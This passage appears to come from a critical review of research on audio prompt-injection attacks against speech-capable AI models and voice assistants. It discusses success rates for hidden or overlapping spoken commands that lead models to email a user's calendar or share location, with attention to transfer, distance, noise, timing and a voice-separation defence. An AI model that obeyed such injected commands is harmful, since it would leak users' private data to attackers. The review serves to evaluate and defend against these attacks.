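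Confirmation requests give the user another chance to notice the attack. When AudioHijack tried to make three models list the user's calendar and email it, it succeeded 95% of the time with Ultravox and 83% with Phi-4-Multimodal, but only 59% with Voxtral-Mini, which frequently asked for confirmation before sending the email. Chen and colleagues fairly call this "modest resistance".

Researchers had tried to account for users' reactions before assistants could send emails in this way. In *SpecPatch*, Guo, Wang and colleagues (2022) criticised earlier attacks for assuming that the user wouldn't notice. They argued that people stay alert for suspicious voices, especially while giving a command, and will try to correct the device if it mishears them. An attack therefore has to work both while the user gives the command and when they try to correct it.

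Guo and colleagues report 100% success despite such interventions, both with sound files and over the air. This rate measures the attack's effect on the speech recognition system, not how many people would become suspicious or whether they would repeat the command, cancel it or unplug the device.

### Model access, distance, noise and timing

AudioHijack needs access to a model's internals. To attack commercial voice agents from Microsoft and Mistral AI, Chen and colleagues therefore made recordings using related, openly available models and sent the recordings to the agents as files. For each kind of misbehaviour, they used 50 recordings that had already worked on the open model. Average success rates ranged from 52% to 98% on the two agents closest to the open models, and from 14% to 65% on a third agent with the same audio encoder but a different language model.

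These results show that the attack can work against a commercial product. But because the researchers started with recordings that had already worked, the rates overstate the chance that a newly made recording would succeed. Chen and colleagues also acknowledge that the attack doesn't yet transfer well between model families.

Liu and colleagues' attacker needs no access to the model but has to be near the device. With the loudspeaker half a metre away, the average success rate fell from 69% when the loudspeaker faced the device to 28% when it was at a right angle. A user might well see a loudspeaker at that distance. Foreign speech also worked from 2 to 5 metres away in 10 of 12 combinations of distance and model. However, the paper reports only one outcome for each combination, and everyone nearby could hear the speech.

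Distance also affects what listeners hear, because a perturbation designed to work after being played across a room is usually more audible. When Qin and colleagues designed masked recordings to withstand echoes, listeners identified the clean version 89% of the time, compared with 66% for masked recordings without that design.

*Hearing Without Noticing?*, which hides commands in carefully chosen music, reports a better result for sound played in a physical setting, where 55.6% of 200 participants took the altered audio to be benign. According to the abstract, this is over 20% better than existing methods, but it is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same people accepted unaltered music. The rate would also be poor for an attack on a group, because if five people in a room judged the music independently, all five would accept it only about 5% of the time.

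Background noise can help hide an attack from people, but it can also interfere with what the microphone receives, so researchers should test listeners and the device in the same noise. Liu and colleagues describe the location-sharing attack in the text as taking place in a noisy office, but the accompanying figure labels the scene quiet, so it isn't clear which conditions the demonstration represents.

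Noise also affects defences. Liu and colleagues built one that separates the voices in a recording and checks whether a second speaker is giving a command. It wrongly flagged at most 1.5% of ordinary requests against background noise from a station, street, bus or park, but 14% in a cafeteria and 35% in an office meeting. So the defence is least practical where users are least likely to be suspicious of another voice. Asking users to confirm flagged requests would reduce the harm from false alarms, but frequent questions would soon annoy them.

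Liu and colleagues' attacker doesn't need precise timing for the attack to succeed, because success stayed level or rose as the injected sound covered more of the user's speech. But when the sound covered more than three-quarters of the speech, the models often completed fewer than 20% of the users' own requests. An attacker who wants the user to get a normal answer therefore has to keep the overlap short, which makes timing important.
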